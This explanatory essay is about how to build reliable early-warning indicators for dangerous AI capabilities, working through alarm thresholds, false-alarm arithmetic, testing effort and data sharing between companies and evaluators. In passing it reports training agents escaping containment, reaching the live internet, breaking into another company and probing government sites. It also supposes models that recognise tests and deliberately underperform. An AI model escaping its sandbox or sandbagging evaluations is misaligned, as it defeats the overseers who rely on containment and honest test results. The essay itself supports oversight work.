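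In August OpenAI let some Astra training continue under stricter security while much of the rest stayed paused. It is debatable whether this met OpenAI's own commitments. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes the framework's promise to "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. The promise covers a model that has reached the Critical level, and OpenAI did not settle whether Astra had done so until September. If a tripwire applies only once the company is sure, the company has no rule to follow in the weeks when it is unsure and the decision is hardest.

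The next warning came on 20 September. An agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and staff received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报. In July, the alert had come eight days after the first break-in at Hugging Face. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed during the September response.

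OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The pause ended on 1 October. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. The wider pause was reasonable even though the agent had done little damage, because the agent had disproved an assumption on which OpenAI's other training also relied.

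*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects to pause again as new problems emerge. By then the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic had called for AI development to slow down, so a joint pause seems less far-fetched than it did in February. But President Trump rejected the idea of "putting on brakes".

### A weekly council on AI risks

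Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, thinks the government should examine such warnings every week. *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, an opinion article published in the Oman Observer in August 2026, sets out the plan. Technical leaders from the main AI companies would meet senior intelligence and security officials to discuss incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of foreign models. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation is and what the government should do if it is true.

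Each meeting would produce a classified assessment with the evidence for and against each scenario. The assessment would go to one senior White House official, who could order more government testing, call an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly believes this needs no new agency or law, and points to an earlier programme at the cybersecurity agency in which competing companies shared information about threats.

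A council could connect warnings that no single company understands. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs in July and August and found three in which its models had escaped onto the public internet. The Beijing newspaper reports that the two companies affected had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. But a council that met weekly would have been too slow to stop the Hugging Face intrusion, which took three days. The council could have discussed the warnings of May and June only if OpenAI had reported them, and OpenAI's own security leaders had not grasped their importance.

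False alarms are a bigger problem. Easterly's examples, including the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Challenger explosion and the Fukushima meltdown, are all disasters that followed ignored warnings, and they leave out warnings that led to nothing. With three escapes in 141,000 runs, a detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of runs would produce 141 false alarms alongside the three real ones. Asking for the most dangerous plausible explanation could lead to more false alarms, because imaginative people can find one for almost any set of signals.

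Suppose the council considers 20 signals a week, and one signal every two years marks a real emergency. If it recognises 90% of emergencies and dismisses 95% of other signals, it will raise about 52 false alarms a year and one true alarm roughly every two years, so fewer than 1% of its alarms will be real. An official who called an emergency response for every alarm would soon lose the confidence of the companies and the president.

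The same alarms would still justify a cheaper response. If a round of government testing costs 1 and could avert a loss of 1,000, it is worthwhile whenever the chance that an alarm is real exceeds 0.1%, and about 0.9% of the council's alarms are real. A pause that costs 20 needs a chance above 2%, so the council's alarm alone would not justify one. If the testing is as accurate as the council and its mistakes are unrelated to the council's, about 13% of the alarms it confirms will be real, which is more than enough to justify the pause.

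## How can a more reliable indicator be built?

Building a reliable indicator requires choosing one harmful event, finding a measurable step that leads to it, and deciding in advance which result will trigger the alarm and what response will follow. It also requires a way to find out when the alarm was wrong. Cyberattacks are the easiest danger to start with, because testers can often see within hours whether a model's attack on a copy of a real network has worked.

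### One event and one measure

Suppose a health ministry wants early warning that criminals without hacking skills could use a freely downloadable AI model to shut down a hospital's computers for more than a day. A broader target, such as "AI-enabled cyberattack", would cover everything from scam emails to national blackouts, so nobody could tell whether a warning had come true. The ministry chooses downloadable models because criminals can run them without a developer's safeguards or monitoring. The strongest models that companies keep on their own servers may already be capable of such an attack, judging by OpenAI's September conclusion about Astra.

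The criminals would have to get into the network, move through it unnoticed, disable important systems and defeat the backups. A model could pass a written test on computer security and still fail at every step. The ministry therefore has models attack private copies of hospital networks, built too recently to be in any model's training data. It measures each attack by the hours a professional would need to carry it out, and records the longest one that a model completes 80% of the time.

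The UK AI Security Institute already measures cyber skills in this way. It limits how much text a model may process during a task and applies its results only to tasks similar to those in its "narrow cyber suite". The ministry would also need to use the same computing budget and tools in every test.

The ministry should also compare the test's predictions with a simple baseline. Repeating the last official figure worked well for flu, but it would always lag behind an ability that keeps doubling, so the ministry adds the usual growth to the last result. Every four months it pays for a full exercise, in which volunteers without hacking experience use a model against a working replica of a hospital. If they managed five-hour attacks last time and ability doubles every four months, the baseline for the next exercise is ten hours. Suppose the test predicts 13 hours and the volunteers manage 12,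 so the test is off by one hour and the baseline by two. If the baseline is more accurate over several rounds, the ministry should drop the test.

### How much warning does an alarm give?

Suppose a complete hospital attack would take a professional 40 hours, and the ministry sets its alarm at a quarter of that, or 10 hours. If models' ability doubles every four months, they reach the alarm level two doublings, or eight months, before the danger level.

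Much of that time is already spoken for. With a test every three months, a model could cross the alarm level just after one test and go unnoticed until the next. Hospitals then need four months to repair known weaknesses and practise restoring their systems. The time left over is:

spare time = D × log₂(danger level / alarm level) − T − P

- D is the time in which ability doubles.
- T is the time between tests.
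- P is the time needed to prepare safeguards.

Here that gives 4 × 2 − 3 − 4 = 1, or one month to spare. If ability doubles every three months instead, it gives 3 × 2 − 3 − 4 = −1, and the safeguards are ready a month too late.

The ministry would get very different answers depending on which published estimate of the growth in AI hacking skills it used. The UK institute's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a doubling time of 9.8 months for the period since 2019 but 5.7 months for the period since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The table applies the same alarm, test interval and preparation time to each estimate.

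| Estimate | Doubling time (months) | Warning (months) | Spare time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, since 2019 | 9.8 | 19.6 | 12.6 |
| UK institute, November 2025 | 8 | 16 | 9 |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | 5.7 | 11.4 | 4.4 |
| UK institute, February 2026 | 4.7 | 9.4 | 2.4 |

An alarm that seemed in November to leave nine months to spare would have left less than three in February. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then significantly outperformed even the faster trend. The UK AI Security Institute cautions that its curve is not a prediction or a fixed law.

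If the doubling time is three months, the ministry can regain its spare month by testing monthly or, at the risk of more false alarms, by lowering the alarm level to about 6.3 hours. A wrong danger level is harder to correct. If criminals need only a 20-hour attack, the ministry loses one doubling of warning time, which is four months at the original pace, and its safeguards are ready three months late. Testing a model for specific dangerous skills when it is near a threshold can also take a few days to a couple of weeks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, and two weeks would use up half of the spare month.

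All these calculations depend on smooth growth. If the best model scores 9 hours and the next one scores 45, the new model passes the alarm and danger levels on the same day, and there are no eight months of warning. Testing released models more often would not help. Developers could look for such jumps before release, and the Frontier Model Forum reports that some have begun building dashboards that track a model's test results during training. Hospitals should also make the cheapest repairs without waiting for an alarm.

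### An automatic response to a first alarm

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* supports if-then commitments because they settle who will act, and how, without requiring anyone to predict when. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review published in April by the research organisation RAND. They point out that policy has changed little even as AI has passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable. They also argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

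This is a good argument against automatically banning a model's release, but a weak one against automatically repeating the test. The cost-loss rule justifies a cheap response even if most alarms are false. The ministry could therefore promise to repeat the test within two weeks and tell hospitals to begin their repairs. It would ask a developer to withhold a model's weights only after a full exercise had confirmed the danger. Sarma and colleagues themselves recommend concrete triggers for reconsidering plans, such as AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

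### How testing effort affects delay

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, offer a mathematical account of how the amount of testing affects the warning. They make four main assumptions:

- All dangers lie on one scale, and each test looks for a particular level on it.
- Tests at level y have a sensitivity, r(y), which rises with more or better testing.
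- Evaluators report the highest level that any test detects.
- No test detects a danger above the model's true level, so there are no false alarms.

If the threshold is y* and the true level has risen to y, the chance that evaluators have missed the crossing is:

P(miss) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y

With a constant sensitivity k, this becomes e^(−k(y − y*)). When k is 0.5, evaluators have a 61% chance of missing a model one level above the threshold but only an 8% chance of missing one five levels above it.

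Bova's team put the threshold at level 5 on a scale of 10 and let AI rise by one level per period. They compared two amounts of testing, one four times as sensitive as the other, and then reduced testing sharply above level 6. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results:

| Sensitivity of testing | Average delay when detected (periods) | Chance of never detecting the crossing |
|---|---|---|
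| 2 throughout | 0.5 | almost 0 |
| 0.5 throughout | 1.5 | just under 10% |
| 2, then 0.1 above level 6 | just under 0.5 | about 10% |
| 0.5, then 0.1 above level 6 | 1.27 | about 40% |

The average delay is shorter in the last row than in the second, although the testing is worse. The average covers only the crossings that evaluators detected, and they missed 40% of all crossings. An evaluator who publishes only an average delay could therefore appear to improve by testing less.

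Less testing also biases the estimate of danger downwards, by an amount that approaches 1/k. This limit is half a level when k is 2 and two levels when k is 0.5. With k at 0.5, light testing would make a model at level 6 appear to be near level 4.

Bova and colleagues advise evaluators to split their budget between tests near current models' level and tests of more severe dangers. If the health ministry used only 40-hour attacks, models might fail them all until shortly before the danger arrived, and the ministry would see no trend. If it used only attacks slightly harder than current models can manage, a sudden advance could take models beyond every test it had.

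The mathematics helps compare testing plans, but nobody can yet use it to calculate the delay for a real set of tests. Bova's team considered evaluations by Apollo Research and METR and found it hard to infer r(y) from them. Real dangerous capabilities also don't lie on one scale, since a model may be excellent at hacking but poor at biology.

The mathematical version leaves out false alarms, which is its most serious limitation. It therefore implies that more testing always helps, but in practice more testing can make alarms less believable. Evaluators who report the highest result from any test are especially likely to raise false alarms. If each of 20 tests wrongly signals danger 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, at least one will do so 64% of the time.

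### A public record of mistakes

If the ministry runs full exercises only on models that set off the alarm, it will find false alarms but not the dangerous models that didn't set it off. Suppose it tests 20 models in a year and four set off the alarm. It should run the exercise on those four and on perhaps four of the other 16, chosen at random. If one of the random four proves dangerous, the best estimate is that about four of the 16 are dangerous, though a sample this small gives only a rough idea.

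For every model, the public log would record the test score, the baseline's prediction, whether the alarm went off and the result of any exercise. Each alarm needs a date by which the ministry will classify it as a hit or a false alarm. Without a deadline, officials could defend any alarm by saying the danger was still to come.

Publishing the rules beforehand makes it harder to change them after an unwelcome result. However, the Frontier Model Forum notes that evaluators often discover design flaws in a test only while running it. The ministry could correct such flaws openly by logging the score under both the old rule and the new one, and rerunning the test on older models to see how much the change affects their scores.

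The exercises have to continue even after their results have matched the test's several times. Naam found that the gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and on real work was widening. From June to October 2026, the length of tasks that agents could complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than extrapolated benchmark results. A conversion from test scores to real ability that was accurate in June could therefore have overestimated ability by October.

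### When do several indicators help?

Sarma and colleagues found that there were no real-time indicators to warn of rapid gains in AI capability. Their review is a synthesis of existing work, and AI models drafted most of its text under the researchers' direction. They propose dashboards that would extend public trackers of computing power and costs with three kinds of information:

- AI's contribution to AI research, such as the share of research engineering tasks that agents complete.
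- The results of developers' tests against their danger thresholds.
- Where possible, the use of autonomous agents in critical or safety-related work.

The dashboards would draw on many fast-changing signals, and analysts would adjust the results using their knowledge of the context. The gap is somewhat smaller now than in April because OpenAI has published figures on its agents' research work. But outsiders still see such figures only when a company decides to release them.

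Several indicators can be much better than one if they make different mistakes. Suppose three indicators each catch 90% of real dangers and give a false alarm in 10% of safe cases, with independent errors. The results depend on how many must agree:

| Rule for raising the alarm | Dangers caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator alone | 90% | 10% |
| Any of the three | 99.9% | 27.1% |
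| At least two of the three | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.1% |

Requiring two of the three indicators to agree catches more dangers and raises fewer false alarms than relying on one. But if, in one dangerous case in ten, the model recognises all three tests and deliberately does badly, no voting rule can catch more than 90% of dangers. Adding a fourth test with the same weakness would not help.

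Indicators can also share errors because they come from the same people. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters and AI laboratories often belong to the same social networks and have similar incentives. Two of the three parts of their dashboard would rely heavily on what developers report about themselves.

The ministry should therefore combine its test with evidence that is prone to different errors, such as hospitals' reports of attempted break-ins. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly recommended that Google monitor indicators of risk other than capabilities. Break-in reports have the usual faults of incident counts, but a model cannot distort them by deliberately underperforming on a test.

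### Checking an alarm for a catastrophe

The ministry may be able to learn whether its alarms were right, because hospital shutdowns are visible and not extremely rare. An indicator for AI-assisted pandemics has no comparable events to check it against. The absence of disasters is also weak evidence, since five years without a catastrophe would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a rate as high as 0.6 a year.

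Researchers can still test some of the steps toward a catastrophe. Suppose ten people a year try to start a pandemic with AI's help. Suppose also that a controlled trial suggests 5% of such people could do the laboratory work, and undercover purchases suggest 10% of those could obtain the materials. Then 0.05 people a year would be expected to succeed at both (10 × 5% × 10%). Nobody can ethically test how often a release would then start a large outbreak. If experts' guesses range from 0.1% to 10%, the expected rate of catastrophes ranges from one every 20,000 years to one every 200.

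The untested last step leaves the total uncertain by a factor of 100, however good the other evidence is. But if better models raise laboratory success from 5% to 20% and the other steps stay the same, the expected number of catastrophes quadruples, whatever the true figure for the last step. Trials can therefore show that the danger is growing without showing how large it is. That is enough to justify more testing, but a decision about a very costly response also depends on the size of the danger.

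The other steps may not stay the same. A model that gives better laboratory advice might also help people get around controls on materials, and the trial would not measure that. Near misses can reveal such connections because they involve several steps. A foiled plot might show how someone obtained both advice and materials. The Hugging Face intrusion showed that agents could escape a test and break into another company in one operation. However, near misses cannot give a reliable rate, because investigators learn only of the ones that somebody noticed.

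The most realistic trials need too many resources to repeat for every model, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests running them periodically to assess the risk from AI in general.

Forecasts of nearer events offer another partial check. Sarma and colleagues recommend tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. They cite an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt in which AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on a mathematics benchmark. In the second year the AI experts improved, but the superforecasters still underestimated it. Such results help officials decide whose forecasts to trust, although someone who predicts benchmark scores well may predict catastrophes poorly.

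### Who should hold the data?

Anyone with enough computing power can test a downloadable model, so the health ministry would not need the developer's permission. A government institute could keep the test networks secret and publish the results. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that this is practical. The institute has tested leading models since November 2023 and found that models' average success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%.

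Independent checks are much harder when the evidence is inside a company, as a disagreement about Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows. In August 2026, Anthropic's public risk report said AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a factor above two plausible. METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

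METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but METR thinks the models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's wider assessment took 11 weeks and included about 15 interviews, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

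With a range that wide, neither METR nor Anthropic could be sure whether the true figure was above or below two. A better threshold would come with a rule for this situation. For example, if the plausible range includes the threshold, the company would start its cheaper precautions and give outside evaluators more data. It would also publish the range, not only its conclusion that the figure was below two.

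METR's access has varied greatly. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR could use the model for ten working days, and Anthropic could review and edit the published summary. METR did not check whether Anthropic had complied with any of its thresholds. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace in its offices and access to internal tools, but it can still require them to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

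Companies could share more evidence without helping their competitors. Sarma and colleagues suggest that developers record their data in standard formats so they could share summaries securely with regulators or trusted evaluators. An agreement could let a company withhold its methods but not the test score, the range of uncertainty or whether the alarm went off. An outside body would keep the log of results, so the company could not quietly delete a missed warning.
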